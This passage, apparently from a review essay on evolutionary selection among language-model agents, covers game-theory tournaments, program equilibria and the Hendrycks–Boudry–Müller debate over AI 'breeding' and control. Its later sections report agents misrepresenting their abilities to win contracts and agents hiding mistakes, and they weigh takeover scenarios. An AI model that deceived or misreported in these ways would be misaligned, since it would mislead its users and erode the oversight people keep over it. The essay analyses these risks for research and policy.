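When there were no errors, aggression usually failed because most of the cooperative strategies were reciprocal. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies, for example, almost never cooperated with its aggressive ones. Against cooperative strategies, cooperators averaged 3.00 per round and aggressors 1.08. Against aggressive strategies, cooperators averaged 1.07 and aggressors 1.02. For all four models in the table, the cooperative attitude earned more than the aggressive one against every type of opponent. The aggressive attitude was therefore strictly dominated, and selection usually removed it.

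Errors weaken this advantage because reciprocal players may respond to an accidental defection with a deliberate one.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. The results in the table come from prompts that described the game in game-theoretic terms. When the prompt instead presented the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 24% of balanced runs without errors, up from 2%. They took over in 77% of runs with an aggressive majority and errors.

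Knowing which company made a model also doesn't reliably predict whether it will cooperate. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma, varying the chance that a game would end, and found OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's aggressive. But in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, cooperation fell among agents built on an OpenAI model.

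Differences between models in these comparisons could also come from coding ability, because each company's model translated its own strategies into code. Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026) removed this problem for models from four Chinese companies by using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all their strategies. Aggressive takeovers still ranged from 1% of balanced runs for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cooperative attitude won most often in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, but in 9 of 12 with a different translator. Much of that difference comes from near-ties with the neutral attitude, so the count is weak evidence of how cooperative these models are.

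Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why cooperation survives in these studies but collapses in the large groups of Willis and colleagues. A likely reason is that a player in a pair can stop cooperating with the player who defected, while a player in an anonymous group of 64 can only stop cooperating with everyone, including those who cooperated. Applying Willis and colleagues' imitation rule to two-player games would help show whether this explains the difference.

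### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents could also cooperate by showing each other their code. Suppose each player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that can read the opponent's program before choosing. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both earn 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated earns at most 1. Computer scientists call such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. The code works like a secret handshake that a defector cannot fake, because copying the code also copies its behaviour.

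Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models would find such arrangements. Agents built on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of a game, saw the opponent's program and the results, and wrote new programs, ten times in all. Some agents aimed only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and some were told to deceive where this helped. The researchers entered each type's average payoffs against each other type into the replicator equation. This calculation applied selection to the agents' instructions after the games, and no program passed from one generation to another.

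In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for any coin, and the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour. The pure payoff maximisers took over this game from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because reciprocal strategies are easy to write there. The averages came from ten runs of each pairing, so small errors in them could change which populations are stable.

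After the first attempt, the agents' programs also relied less on the opponent's code and more on the history of play. The experiment therefore shows little about how selection would act on programs that depend on reading each other's code.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In all these experiments, researchers controlled how agents reproduced. Whether selection outside the laboratory would be dangerous is disputed. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will come to meet Lewontin's conditions, and that competition among companies and militaries would then favour agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. He expected selfish agents to have an advantage, using "selfish" for behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this.

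The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that people direct the evolution of AI much as breeders direct the evolution of dogs. Breeders have selected dogs that obey and don't attack people, and developers can likewise select AI systems for the traits they want. Even fierce competition between companies does not necessarily favour selfish systems if customers prefer docile ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

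In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *PNAS* that such evolution may soon become possible. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment without that control. The three researchers expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit improvements made during use and redesign itself without waiting for random mutations. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce.

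Boudry responded in a July 2026 *PNAS* commentary, "Domesticated, not feral". He accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought Müller and colleagues overstated how close it is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that people who apply this principle tend to ignore the benefits a society gives up, and cites opposition to nuclear power as an example. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about how urgent the threat is than about that policy.

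They also disagree about what deception by current models shows. Müller and colleagues see a capability that AI systems could use to gain leverage over people. Boudry sees only the appearance of deception, because deceiving people does not affect how widely a deployed model spreads. He is right that a false answer is not evidence of a drive to survive. But his claim about spread does not hold if firms keep the agents whose work looks best. An agent that hides its mistakes may then outlast one that reports them, unless the firm checks. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. Those agents rewrote their own instructions, so the change came from learning rather than selection, but other users could copy the successful instructions.

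The arithmetic market shows a weakness in the comparison with breeding. The experimenters controlled all reproduction, yet charging for tokens produced agents that were usually wrong. Breeders can have the same problem: selecting for flat faces left some dogs struggling to breathe. Boudry accepts that developers may increasingly select for behaviour without understanding what produces it, but notes that dog breeders did this for millennia. His comparison is most reassuring when people can see harmful traits and select against them.

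Breeders may also have conflicting aims. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, each user chose their own assistant but nobody controlled the whole population, and in large groups the users' choices produced a result that was bad for almost everyone. Such a market has features of both scenarios. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication, and by that test house cats are only partly domesticated. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to decide when an AI system can evolve enough to require controls.

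### Selfish agents and rational agents

Hendrycks's claim that selection favours selfish agents differs from the claim that it favours game-theoretically rational ones. The two have the same implication in the public goods game with 64 players, where a player who cares only about her own payoff should contribute nothing, but not in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where aggressive strategies did worse than reciprocal ones against every type of opponent. With few competitors, their implications can differ in the opposite direction, because selection can favour spite over the best reply.

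In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's "selfish" strategies still achieved good welfare because, despite their label, those strategies often cooperated. Groups of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. The effects of selecting for a selfish prompt therefore depend on the model that receives it.

A selfish assistant in those simulations tried to get as much as possible for its own user, so its success is not evidence that selection favours agents that turn against the people they serve. Testing that claim would require a market in which agents can spread by giving their own customers less than they paid for. The token market came closest, because agents received the full 100 units for each answer even when nine out of ten answers were wrong. But those agents had no plan to cheat anyone, and in the market that fined errors,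 selection favoured accurate agents instead.
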